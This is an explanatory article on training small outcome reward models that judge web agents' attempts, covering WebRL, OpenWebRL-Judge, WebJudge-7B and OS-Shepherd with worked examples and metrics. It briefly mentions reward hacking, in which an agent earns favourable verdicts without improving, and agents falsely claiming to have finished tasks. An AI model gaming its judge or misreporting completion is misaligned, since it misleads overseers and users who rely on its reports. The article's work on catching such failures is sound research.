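# Small outcome reward models for web agents, trained on the verdicts of frontier-model judges

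## What is an outcome reward model, and why train a small one for web agents?

A web agent is an AI model that carries out tasks in a web browser by clicking, typing and moving from page to page. An outcome reward model is a second model that takes in the record of an attempt and returns a verdict on whether the task succeeded. Researchers often need tens of thousands of these verdicts to train a web agent by trial and error. They usually get them by prompting a large commercial model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to act as a judge. Since 2024, several groups have instead trained much smaller models for the job, with roughly 4 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

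### One attempt, from instruction to verdict

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete example of an agent's attempt at a task. The agent was asked to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. On the doctor directory Healthgrades, it clicked the search box, typed "dentist" and pressed Enter. It then opened the rating filter, selected five stars and applied it. In its fourth and last step, it answered with a dentist in Quincy, Washington, 0.2 miles away, with a rating of 5.0 from a single review.

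On a quick reading this looks fine. The filter worked, and the dentist really was the nearer of the two results on the page. But the agent never entered the zip code. The search had stayed on Quincy throughout, and the address in the agent's own answer has a different zip code, 98848. The judge model received the instruction, the list of actions, the final answer and three screenshots, and it returned "not success". In Yang and colleagues' training, every attempt that the agent finishes with an answer calls for a decision like this one, and anyone who read only the final answer could easily get it wrong. (Attempts that break off without an answer never reach the judge: a fixed rule denies them the reward.)

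The record of an attempt is its trajectory. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, write it as a sequence

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

where each o is what the browser showed, each a is an action and each r is the agent's stated reason for that action. An outcome reward model turns the instruction and this sequence into a single verdict, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no separate credit for good steps along the way. In practice few judges receive the whole sequence. Yang and colleagues give theirs the full list of actions but only three recent screenshots, however long the attempt was.

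The agent under training is the policy: a rule, held in the model's parameters, for choosing the next action from what has happened so far. In online reinforcement learning the current policy makes fresh attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions in well-rewarded attempts more likely. Yang and colleagues have the policy try each task five times and score every attempt against its group:

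advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the judge accepts one of the five attempts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The accepted attempt therefore gets an advantage of +2, and the others get −0.5 each. Training then raises the probability of everything the policy wrote in the accepted attempt and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the others. If all five rewards are equal, there is nothing to compare, and the procedure drops the group. The calculation is the same when the verdict is wrong, so if the judge had accepted the dentist in Quincy, training would have reinforced ignoring the zip code.

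A frontier judge is a large general model, usually proprietary, that researchers prompt to give the verdict. Distillation means training a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. A distilled judge is an outcome reward model trained on the verdicts of one or more larger judges. For example, Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts from GPT-4.1. An earlier system, WebRL (2024), also took its rewards from a trained judge, but on self-hosted websites rather than the open web.

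### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can make two kinds of error. A false success is a failed attempt that the judge accepts, and a false rejection is a successful attempt that it rejects. The table below uses invented numbers for a judge that has evaluated 100 attempts.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent really succeeded | 36 | 4 (false rejections) | 40 |
| Agent really failed | 12 (false successes) | 48 | 60 |
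| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

Precision is the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, here 36 of 48, or 75%. Success recall is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. Fail recall is the share of real failures that the judge rejects, here 48 of 60, or 80%. The terms "success recall" and "fail recall" come from *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for judges of computer-using agents.

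Lù and colleagues treat precision as the main metric for training, because each false success adds noise to the reward, while a false rejection mostly wastes a good attempt. But precision depends on the agent as well as the judge. If both recalls stay the same and the agent succeeds on only 10 attempts in 100, the judge accepts 9 real successes and 18 failures, and its precision drops from 75% to 33%. Precision measured on a strong agent can therefore greatly overstate the same judge's precision at the start of training, when the policy is still weak.

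### Four ways to get a verdict

| Source of the verdict | Coverage | Price | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check (a program for one task) | Tasks with a written check, on a site the program can inspect | Expert work once per task, then almost nothing | Rejects correct answers in unexpected wording |
| Human rater | Any well-recorded attempt | Many minutes of skilled work per attempt | Raters disagree on unclear cases |
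| Prompted frontier judge | Any well-recorded attempt | Roughly 1 to 10 US cents per attempt | Accepts unfinished tasks |
| Trained small model | Any well-recorded attempt, with less assurance far from its training data | Labels and training once, then cheap to run | Repeats its teacher's mistakes and adds its own |

Where they exist, rule-based checks give the cleanest signal of whether an agent completed its task. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working websites of four common kinds (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system), filled with data from real sites, and 812 tasks, each with its own check. If the task is a question, the check compares the agent's answer with a reference answer. Depending on the task, the two must be identical, the answer must contain certain strings, or GPT-4 decides whether they mean the same thing. If the task involves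 changing something, the check inspects the site. For example, one task is to post a question about whether one needs a car in New York. The check fetches the newest post, confirms that its URL is in the NYC forum and looks for the words "a car in NYC" in the text. Other checks query the site's database.

Such a check takes little compute and gives the same result every time, so it suits reinforcement learning well. It can also be very accurate. *TimeWarp*, a benchmark for web agents, has these checks for 229 of its 231 goals. *TimeWarp* (2026) reports that they agreed with a GPT-5.1 judge on 99.87% of the trajectories collected from a teacher model.

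WebArena's original checks did much worse. When an agent answered that the closest national park to Portland "is Acadia National Park", the program rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 trajectories from five benchmarks and found that the official checks had a precision of 83.8% but a success recall of only 55.9%, which means they marked over two-fifths of the real successes as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined attempts that benchmarks had scored as failures and found that five of 23 from WebArena had succeeded. It found no wrong verdicts among 24 from WorkArena, whose programs read the records of a business software platform. These samples are small, but the difference makes sense because a program that reads a database field has fewer ways to go wrong than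 one that matches free text.

Careful work can fix much of this. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a later release with audited tasks and reference answers. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) uses a slower method, in which human reviewers recheck every failed attempt and overturn the verdict only when the evidence shows that the agent met the requirements.

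### Why live websites seldom have rule-based checks

WebArena's checks work because the researchers own the websites. They can reset each site to the same starting state before an attempt, their programs can read the database afterwards, and the content changes only when an agent changes it. Zhou and colleagues avoided live sites for these reasons, and because live sites use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block bots.

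A check on somebody else's website can usually use only what the pages show, and the pages change. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Prices and availability change even faster. The benchmark AssistantBench avoids this problem by including only questions whose answers stay fixed, but that rules out questions about up-to-date information and tasks that end in an action rather than an answer. Even then, Dong and colleagues traced 5 of 23 recorded failures on AssistantBench to broken tasks; in one, the agent met a search-engine error and then a CAPTCHA.

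Yang and colleagues trained on about 2,200 live-web tasks, nearly three times as many as in the whole of WebArena, and someone would have had to write and maintain a program to check each one. Sun and colleagues point out that a program that inspects a website can't be used on stored trajectories, because no live environment remains to inspect. *WebAnything* (2026) describes a system that automatically rebuilds real websites as self-contained test environments, which could make such checks possible on many more sites. Each task would still need its own check, and the rebuilt site would have to behave like the original.

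### From prompted judges to small ones

Human raters can handle live websites, and researchers generally treat their labels as ground truth, though raters sometimes disagree. When a second expert relabeled one agent's WebArena trajectories for Lù and colleagues, the two experts agreed on success 89.3% of the time. The main obstacle is the time labeling takes. Sun and colleagues spent about 800 hours labeling 1,019 trajectories, with three annotators for each and senior reviewers for the disputed ones. That is about 47 minutes per trajectory, or around 16 per annotator. Yang and colleagues collected about 54,000 trajectories during training, and a single annotator would have needed some 14,000 hours to label them at 16 minutes each.

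In early 2024, two groups tried using a general model to judge agents' attempts. The WebVoyager paper, which introduced a web agent and benchmark, used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, in place of human raters. *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) focused on such judges and measured how good their verdicts were. In one design, GPT-4V received the instruction, the actions and the last screenshot. In the other, a smaller model described the screenshot in words and GPT-4 decided from the description. The verdicts matched WebArena's own checks on 80.6% of attempts with the first design and 82.1% with the second.

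Those figures are less impressive than they sound because the agent passed only about 15.6% of the tasks. A judge that rejected every attempt would have matched the checks about 84% of the time, and the checks themselves were unreliable. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of a judge, which is why the two recalls matter. The verdicts were still more useful than rejecting everything would have been. When the agent reflected on the attempts that the GPT-4V judge had rejected and tried again, its success rate rose by 29% in relative terms. The models of 2024 are out of date, but the basic arrangement is still used.

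Frontier judges have since become much better, but they are still not dependable. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models against human labels on web, mobile and desktop tasks, and the most accurate, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Across all the models, wrongly accepted attempts outnumbered wrongly rejected ones three to one. Lù and colleagues give a typical example of a wrong acceptance. A user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found the right cereal, put it in the cart, reported what it had found and stopped, and the judge counted this as a purchase.

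Cost is the more immediate reason to train a small model. A typical training run by Yang and colleagues takes 43,200 judge calls, which cost about $545 with GPT-4.1, and the strongest judges cost several times more per verdict. Relying on a proprietary service also makes the work harder for other groups to reproduce, whereas a small model with public parameters can run on a laboratory's own machines. Sun and colleagues say their OS-Shepherd judges, which have 9 and 35 billion parameters, cost 30 to 60 times less than the frontier judges. A small model may also replace only part of the large one's work. WebJudge-7B, as Xue and colleagues introduced it, only picks out the important screenshots, and a larger model still gives the verdict.

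Whether a small judge is worth training depends on three things: how often its verdicts agree with those of its teacher and, more importantly, with those of people; how much money and time it saves after accounting for the teacher's labels and the training; and where it fails. The last is the hardest to predict. A small judge may encounter websites and agents unlike any in its training data, and the policy it rewards keeps changing, possibly toward reward hacking, in which the agent learns to get favorable verdicts without getting better at the task.

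## How did WebRL train its 8-billion-parameter reward model?

WebRL is a method for training web agents that researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI released in November 2024 and presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. Its agents worked on five of WebArena's self-hosted sites. Rule-based checks already existed for these sites, but the researchers planned to have the agent practice on thousands of newly invented tasks that had none. They therefore used the existing checks to train a reward model that could judge the new tasks (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *WebRL*).

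### Labels from programs, not from GPT-4

The reward model is not a distilled copy of GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the new practice tasks, and the paper compares the reward model with three judges built on GPT-4, but none of these models supplied the verdicts that the reward model learned from.

The labels came from the checks in WebArena-Lite, a revised version of WebArena with 165 human-verified test tasks and a separate training set of 1,186 examples. Each example has an instruction, a trajectory and a check. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a later project on the same sites, reports that WebArena-Lite's creators produced the trajectories by writing scripts that operate the browser and solve each type of task.

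Scripts that always solve their tasks give a judge no examples of failure, so Qi and colleagues had several agents attempt the training tasks. They also reworded the instructions, changed details such as place and product names, and adjusted the checks to match. The checks marked each attempt as a success or a failure. Together with the original examples, this gave 12,200 labeled trajectories.

GPT-4 may still have had a small part in this. Some of WebArena's original checks use it to judge whether an answer means the same as the reference answer, which is a much narrower question than whether an agent completed a task. A few of these checks may have remained in the training set.

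The labels also repeat the checks' mistakes. The human verification covered the 165 test tasks, not the training set, and WebArena's original checks often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. A model trained on such labels could learn to reject those answers too.

### What the model reads and returns

The reward model is a version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Its input is the instruction, the list of the agent's actions and the HTML of the last page. (The prompt labels the HTML "The Current Screenshot", but the model receives no images.) Qi and colleagues left out the earlier pages because the training examples had a limit of 16,384 tokens and a single page of HTML can take up thousands.

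The agent annotates its actions, which partly makes up for the missing pages. In one example, a user wants the canceled orders for Jennifer White, sorted by decreasing total value. The agent clicks on a numbered element and comments that this is the "Orders" link. It can also add a note that quotes information from the page. If the answer depends on something the agent saw three pages earlier, such a note may be the judge's only record of it, and the judge cannot check whether the agent copied it correctly.

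The prompt tells the model to answer YES or NO. Instead of letting it write an answer, Qi and colleagues compare the probabilities that it gives to the two words:

verdict = 1 if P(YES) > P(NO), otherwise 0

The method needs only one pass through the model and always yields a usable verdict. But it produces no explanation, so a researcher who disagrees with a verdict can't see what the model overlooked. Training took only about 380 updates, from four passes over 12,200 examples in batches of 128.

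### How accurate was it?

Qi and colleagues compared the reward model with three prompted judges on two sets of attempts. The checks supplied the correct verdicts for the WebArena-Lite test tasks, and people supplied them for another 100 attempts. Two of the prompted judges used Pan and colleagues' designs and prompts.

| Judge | What it sees of the last page | Accuracy against checks | Accuracy against people |
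|---|---|---|---|
| WebRL's reward model (8B) | HTML | 80.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | HTML | 71.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo with a captioning model | Description of the screenshot | 72.6% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4V | Screenshot | 71.2% | 70.5% |

The comparison with plain GPT-4-Turbo is the most informative because both models were given the same information about each attempt. The small model was about 8 or 9 points more accurate, but it had been trained on thousands of labeled attempts on the same sites, while GPT-4-Turbo had only a prompt.

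One might suspect that the small model had merely learned the quirks of the checks, such as which wordings they accept. That would raise its score in the first column without making it a better judge. The human labels count against this explanation, because the small model's accuracy hardly drops when people decide what is correct. But 100 attempts is a small sample. The margin of error on 79.4% is about 8 points either way, and the lead over the best GPT-4 judge on those attempts is only 6 points. (Accuracy on exactly 100 attempts should also be a whole percentage, so this figure is probably an average of some kind.)

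A bigger problem is that Qi and colleagues report only accuracy, not precision or the two recalls. After the initial training described below, their 8-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 20.6% of the test tasks. A judge that always answered NO would therefore be right on 79.4% of that agent's attempts, which by coincidence is also the reward model's accuracy against human judgments. The reward model clearly didn't always answer NO, because the agent would then have had no successes to learn from. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures how many of the attempts it accepted had actually failed.

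### How the verdicts train the agent

Training starts with imitation: the agent learns to reproduce the scripts' trajectories. It then attempts the training tasks, and the checks pick out the ones it fails. After that come eight phases of reinforcement learning, each of which goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives examples of failed tasks and writes new ones of similar difficulty. A filter removes tasks that the sites don't support, such as booking a hotel on the map site, until 500 remain.
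2. The agent attempts the new tasks.
3. The reward model gives each attempt a verdict.
4. The agent trains on these attempts and on a selection of earlier successes.
5. Accepted attempts go into a store of past successes, called the replay buffer. The instructions of rejected attempts join the pool of failed tasks.

Over eight phases, this produces 4,000 new tasks, more than three times the number of training examples with checks. A typical new task asks for the order quantities in the shop's best-seller report for October 2022, and writing a check for it would require finding the right answer first.

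WebRL also has to decide which actions deserve credit. Yang and colleagues do this by comparing five attempts at the same task. Qi and colleagues instead train a second model, the value network, to estimate how promising the agent's position is at each step. They then calculate the advantage of an action from that estimate and the verdict:

advantage = λ × (r + γV′ − V) + (1 − λ) × (γᵏR − V)

Here V and V′ are the estimates before and after the action, R is the reward model's verdict and k is the number of steps left. The immediate reward r is zero until the last step. The discount γ, which Qi and colleagues set to 0.9, makes distant rewards count for less. λ sets the balance between the first part, which measures whether the action improved the agent's position, and the second, which measures whether the attempt turned out better than expected.

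In an invented example, a click raises the estimate from 0.3 to 0.5 with two steps to go, and λ is 0.5. The first part is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.15. If the verdict is YES, the second part is 0.81 − 0.3 = 0.51, and the advantage is 0.33. If the verdict is NO, the second part is −0.3, and the advantage is −0.075. So the same click counts as good or bad depending on the verdict, but the value network reduces the penalty for a sensible step in a rejected attempt.

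The update then moves the probability of each action toward a target:

target probability = reference probability × exp(advantage / β)

The reference probability comes from a fixed copy of the agent, and β controls how far the agent may move from that copy. With β = 1, a YES in the example multiplies the probability of the click by about 1.39, and a NO multiplies it by about 0.93.

The replay buffer keeps the agent from forgetting what it has learned. When Qi and colleagues removed it, performance declined over the phases. They store only successful attempts because adding failed ones made progress slower and less steady. A failed attempt often contains many correct steps, and its final reward of zero counts against all of them. They also replay only the stored attempts whose actions the agent gives an average probability between 0.5 and 0.95, which excludes very predictable and very surprising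 ones.

This arrangement lets the reward model's mistakes affect later phases of training. If the model wrongly marks an attempt as a success, the attempt earns a reward and enters the replay buffer, where later phases can train on it again. The task also stays out of the pool of failures, so GPT-4o doesn't write new practice tasks based on it.

### How much did the agent improve?

Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 8 of the 165 test tasks (4.8%) before training, 34 (20.6%) after imitation and 70 (42.4%) after the eight phases. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded on 17.6% with a simple prompt. The rule-based checks scored this test, so Llama-3.1-8B can't have reached 42.4% just by learning to get high scores from the reward model.

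Qi and colleagues got similar results with another small model, GLM-4-9B, which went from 6.1% to 43.0%. They also trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, which reached 49.1%. The abstract by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) in the ICLR proceedings gives 47.3% for this larger agent, but the same 42.4% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The code repository, THUDM's *WebRL* (2024), has only the 8-billion-parameter reward model available for download. If they also used it to train the larger agent, a reward model can apparently help train an agent almost nine times its size.

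It is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the reward model. Over a third of the rise from 4.8% to 42.4% came from imitation, before the reward model had judged any attempts. For the rest of the rise, the paper's comparisons mostly show how much the other parts of the method matter. Qi and colleagues trained three rival methods on the first phase's tasks, two of them using the attempts WebRL's agent had made at those tasks. The tasks had no checks, so the rivals presumably relied on the same reward model, yet they reached only 23.0%, 28.5% and 30.3%. WebRL itself learned more slowly and leveled off lower when it was limited to the first phase's tasks.

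That last result is indirect evidence for the reward model, since a steady supply of new tasks is useful only if something can judge the agent's attempts at them. But Qi and colleagues never swapped the reward model for a different judge. An agent trained on GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts might have done much worse, or nearly as well at a higher price. The experiments show that a judge with about 80% accuracy was good enough for a large improvement, but not that the extra 8 points over GPT-4 were necessary.

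The setting also favored the reward model. WebRL trained, tested and used it on the same five websites, and its training attempts came from agents much like the one it later judged. The results therefore don't show how well such models judge attempts on unfamiliar sites.

### WebAgent-R1: rewards without a reward model

Wei and colleagues trained their agent, WebAgent-R1, without a reward model. They used only the 647 WebArena tasks that already had checks, and took every reward from those checks. They list the need to train a reward model among the complications that make earlier methods less practical. On the same 165 test tasks, their version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 44.8%, compared with 42.4% for WebRL.

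The two results aren't independent, so they don't show that the reward model was unnecessary. Wei and colleagues started the reinforcement learning of their 8-billion-parameter agent from the Llama model that the WebRL team had published. According to THUDM's repository, that model is the finished agent, after all eight phases; the repository provides only code and data for the imitation stage. WebAgent-R1 therefore seems to have started with everything that WebRL's agent had learned from its reward model, and the checks added 2.4 points to reach 44.8%.

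Even those 2.4 points are uncertain, because they amount to four tasks out of 165. The change also differed by site, with success rising from 31.1% to 44.4% in the shop and falling from 63.2% to 47.4% on the forum. When Qi and colleagues changed only the prompt GPT-4o uses to write new tasks, WebRL's result varied between 40.6% and 43.6%. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, a statistical study of such training, warns that results often depend on random seeds and on the settings for generating text. *WEBSERV* (2025) adds that WebAgent-R1's parallel attempts share one web server, so they can interfere with each other and make training unstable.

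A smaller agent in the same paper gives a cleaner result. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B without using WebRL's model.

| Agent | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Source of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Qi and colleagues) | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% | Reward model |
| Qwen2.5-3B (Wei and colleagues) | 6.1% | 20.0% | 33.9% | Rule-based checks |

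Training with checks alone therefore produced a gain of 13.9 points, starting from almost the same level as WebRL's agent. WebRL's larger gain of 21.8 points doesn't prove that a reward model is better, because the agents also differ in size and training method, and WebRL had many more tasks. Reinforcement learning on these sites can clearly work without a reward model, but a reward model makes it possible to train on tasks that nobody has written a check for.

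Neither source of rewards helps an agent that almost never succeeds. When Wei and colleagues skipped the imitation stage, their 3-billion-parameter agent started with a 6.1% success rate and got slightly worse with training, probably because it produced so many malformed actions that it hardly ever earned a reward.

### Work since WebRL

Researchers now use WebRL mainly as a baseline. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *DynaWeb* that an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with WebRL succeeded on 26.7% of tasks on the full WebArena benchmark and 32.6% on live websites. Their own method, which trains the agent largely on web pages simulated by a language model, reached 31.0% and 38.7%. Qi and colleagues used different tasks and a different setup, so the 26.7% doesn't contradict their earlier 42.4%.

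Newer systems also tend to work from screenshots instead of HTML. *WebGym* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter visual agent that improved from 26.2% to 42.9% on WebGym's own test tasks. The agent trains only on successful attempts, so a false rejection just wastes an attempt. In WebRL, it can also make the agent less likely to repeat the right actions.

Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter visual agent on the open web, using a judge they had distilled from GPT-4.1 instead of one trained on rule-based checks.

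## How is a frontier judge distilled into a small model?

To build that judge, Yang and colleagues collected 12,500 attempts with GPT-4.1's verdicts and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write out the reasoning and the verdict. Xue and colleagues trained WebJudge-7B only to rate screenshots. Sun and colleagues used more teacher models and far more data for their OS-Shepherd models, and added a second stage of training.

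| | OpenWebRL-Judge-8B | WebJudge-7B | OS-Shepherd (9B and 35B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 3.7, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Several strong judges, with reasoning mostly from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Training data | 12,500 attempts | Screenshots from three agents' attempts | 96,600 samples from about 70,000 attempts |
| Screenshots it reads | Three recent ones | All, one at a time | Usually the last five |
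| What it writes | Reasoning, then a verdict | A description and a score for each screenshot | Reasoning, then a verdict |
| Larger model still needed? | No | Yes, for two calls per attempt | No |

### OpenWebRL-Judge: one teacher

The judge reads a list of the agent's actions, each with a short message from the browser software, which compares the page before and after the action and records what changed. For example, it may record that a click opened a new page, that scrolling had no effect, or that a field contains "New York, NY" although the agent typed something else. The judge sees only three screenshots, so these messages are often its only evidence of how the earlier steps turned out. Because the browser software writes them, the agent's misunderstandings can't distort them.

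The judge's input excludes the agent's own reasoning, which matters in the dentist example. Just before answering, the agent wrote that the dentists were "near Quincy, WA (zip code 98011 area)". This was wrong and might have misled a judge that read it. The judge instead received a browser message showing that the first search had led to dentists in Quincy.

Yang and colleagues instruct the judge to treat the screenshots as the strongest evidence and to trust them over the action list and the final answer. It has to explain itself first and give the verdict last. For the dentist attempt, the explanation is about 140 words long. It restates the task and the agent's steps, and then sets out the evidence:

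1. The second screenshot shows dentists near Quincy, not near 98011.
2. The third screenshot shows that the filtered results are in Quincy too, at 0.2 and 0.6 miles from the center of that search.
3. The answer offers no evidence that the dentist is near 98011, so the agent did not complete the task.

A simple program turns the text into a reward. It looks for "NOT SUCCESS" before it looks for "SUCCESS", because the longer phrase contains the shorter one. If it finds neither, the attempt counts as a failure.

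### What does the written reasoning add?

Yang and colleagues give no formula for the judge's training loss, but the standard loss for teaching a model to reproduce a text is

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is everything the judge reads, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens (words or parts of words) of the target text, with the reasoning first and the verdict at the end. Each p is the probability that the student gives to the next token of that text. With a bare yes-or-no target, like the one for WebRL's reward model, only one term remains:

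loss = −log p(verdict | x)

If the student gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.6, this loss is 0.51, and training raises the probability. But the target doesn't include the reason the attempt failed, so the student would need many such examples to learn to compare the place in the instruction with the place on the page. When the target includes the reasoning, a single example identifies the search location and the two screenshots that show it.

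The longer target has a weakness, though. In the dentist example, the verdict is two words out of almost 150, so it makes up very little of the loss. It is also the easiest part to predict, because during training the student has already been given the target's reasoning, which ends by concluding that the agent failed. The difficult prediction comes much earlier, where the text names the place the search had stayed on. In use, the student has to write the reasoning itself, and if it gets the place wrong, the verdict will probably be wrong too.

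Yang and colleagues report no comparison between training a judge on verdicts with reasoning and training it on verdicts alone, so we don't know how much the reasoning improved their judge. The reasoning does give researchers an explanation for each verdict, which WebRL's judge doesn't provide, but the model has to generate a paragraph for every attempt.

The choice of attempts probably matters too. All 12,500 came from online training, so they resemble the attempts the judge will later evaluate. Such data is also easy to get, since a typical training run with GPT-4.1 as the judge already produces more than three times as many verdicts. Yang and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge.

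The main risk is relying on a single teacher. If GPT-4.1 misjudges an attempt, the student learns to make the same mistake, and there is no second judge to catch it. GPT-4.1 also influenced the agent before reinforcement learning, when the agent learned from 412 demonstrations by a larger open model. GPT-4.1 had decided which demonstrations counted as successful, so its judgment still affects the agent when the distilled judge provides the rewards.

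### WebJudge-7B: distilling only one step

Xue and colleagues started from the problem of long attempts. A judge that sees only the last screenshot can miss an earlier mistake, but OpenAI's web agent Operator often produces more than 100 screenshots, which is too many for a model to read at once. Their judge, WebJudge, divides the work into three steps:

1. A large model reads the instruction and lists the requirements for success.
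2. A model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. A large model reads the instruction, the requirements, the actions and the selected screenshots, and gives the verdict.

For the dentist task, the requirements would be that the person is a dentist, has five stars and is the closest to 98011. A page of search results for Quincy should get a high score because it is relevant to the last requirement, while a page still loading should get a low one.

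The second step takes one call per screenshot, so an attempt with 100 screenshots needs 102 calls in all. WebJudge-7B takes over only this step, so the large model makes two calls per attempt, however long the attempt is.

Xue and colleagues produced the training data by having four models carry out the second step: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7, and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The screenshots came from attempts by three web agents, and they set aside attempts by three other agents for testing. They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a much smaller model in the same family as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to write similar descriptions and scores.

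The name "WebJudge-7B" can mislead, because the model isn't an outcome reward model on its own. In the results Xue and colleagues report under that name, a large model such as o4-mini still lists the requirements and makes the decision.

Splitting the work this way makes the small model's task easier, because describing one page is simpler than judging a whole attempt. A slightly wrong score often does no harm, since the large model still receives the other relevant screenshots. The serious mistake is dropping the only screenshot that shows a failure, because the large model cannot recover it. However, the judge as a whole still depends on a large model.

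WebJudge also differs from OpenWebRL-Judge in that it doesn't receive the agent's final answer. Xue and colleagues leave it out partly because some agents don't return one and partly because agents often make false claims in it. But this must make some tasks harder to judge. If an agent opens the right page and then reports the wrong price, the screenshots would look the same as in a successful attempt.

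### OS-Shepherd: many teachers

OS-Shepherd judges agents on desktops and phones as well as on the web. About 37% of the verdicts that Sun and colleagues collected, and 44% of the final training samples, concern web tasks. The attempts came from agents built on five model families (Claude, Gemini, GPT, Kimi and Qwen) and from existing open datasets. Sun and colleagues collected many failures because a judge trained on few of them has little chance to learn to recognize them. In their own web data, only 45% of the verdicts were successes.

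They turned these attempts into training samples as follows:

1. Strong judges evaluated each attempt, some of them with different selections of screenshots. This gave 321,631 verdicts, or roughly four per attempt.
2. A filter kept an attempt only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges dissented. About 85% of the attempts passed.
3. The agreed verdict became the label. The reasoning came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro if it had judged the attempt and agreed with the label, and otherwise from another judge that agreed.
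4. Each attempt supplied one or two samples. In some the student writes only its reasoning and a verdict, and in others it also rates the agent's efficiency and any unwanted side effects.

Sun and colleagues used several judges' verdicts to set the label. Freely mixing the judges' writing styles made early training unstable, so they took most of the reasoning from one model, which solved the problem. They also varied the number of screenshots in the samples so that the student wouldn't depend on one format.

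Sun and colleagues trained two student models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to reproduce the judge's reasoning and verdict. They made three passes over the data but kept the model from the end of the first, because it improved little after that.

Unlike OpenWebRL-Judge, OS-Shepherd reads the agent's stated reasoning at every step. When Sun and colleagues tested prompted judges, removing both the reasoning and the actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, and removing only the reasoning lowered it by 1.8. So the reasoning helps a little, but it also exposes the judge to the agent's false beliefs. In the dentist example, OS-Shepherd would have read the false remark about the zip code.

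### The second stage: training against false successes

After this first stage, the models still had trouble judging failed attempts in which the agent claimed to have finished. Sun and colleagues picked about 3,100 attempts for further training. Most were false successes that the model accepted when it always chose its most likely next token, but sometimes rejected when its output was partly random. They also included some ordinary successes to keep the model from learning to reject too much.

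The training method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the same kind of group comparison that Yang and colleagues use for their web agent. Here the judge itself is the policy. It writes eight evaluations of the same attempt, and each earns a reward:

- 1 for the correct verdict in the required format
- 0.1 for the wrong verdict in the required format
- 0 for anything in the wrong format

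Suppose an attempt failed, and three of the eight evaluations correctly mark it as a failure while the other five mark it as a success. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.44. The three correct evaluations each get an advantage of about +1.29, and the other five each get about −0.77. Training then makes the text of the correct evaluations more likely, including any remark that the agent searched in the wrong town or never pressed "Submit".

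This also explains the choice of attempts. When all eight rewards are equal, the method has nothing to compare. It therefore works best on attempts that the model sometimes judges correctly, and it can do little about a failure that the model never recognizes.

At this stage, the model earns the full reward for any reasoning that leads to the correct verdict. Because it is no longer copying a teacher's text, it can find checks that Gemini didn't write down. But poor reasoning also earns the full reward if the verdict happens to be right.

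The second stage is short, with about 150 updates on 16 attempts each. A small penalty keeps the model close to its first-stage version. The image-processing part of the model doesn't change, so the model can learn to give the screenshots more weight but not to extract more detail from them. Most of the false successes came from desktop tasks, so web tasks are under-represented.

The judge's accuracy rose from about 70% to 77% on a small validation set of similar attempts. On a broader range of attempts, Sun and colleagues found that the second stage mainly changed the kind of errors the judge made. It caught more failures but also rejected more real successes, which can be better for training an agent.

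### Why keep only the verdicts that judges agree on?

Judges make some of their mistakes at random. When Sun and colleagues repeated a judge's evaluation of the same attempt with some randomness in its output, 6 to 9% of the verdicts changed. A training set with one verdict per attempt probably contains many labels that a second call would reverse.

Agreement filtering, which keeps only unanimous verdicts, is good at removing independent errors. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right on 72.9% of attempts and all three are wrong on 0.1%. The filter therefore discards 27% of the attempts, and about one in 730 of the remaining labels is wrong. Researchers can accept losing these attempts when collecting training data.

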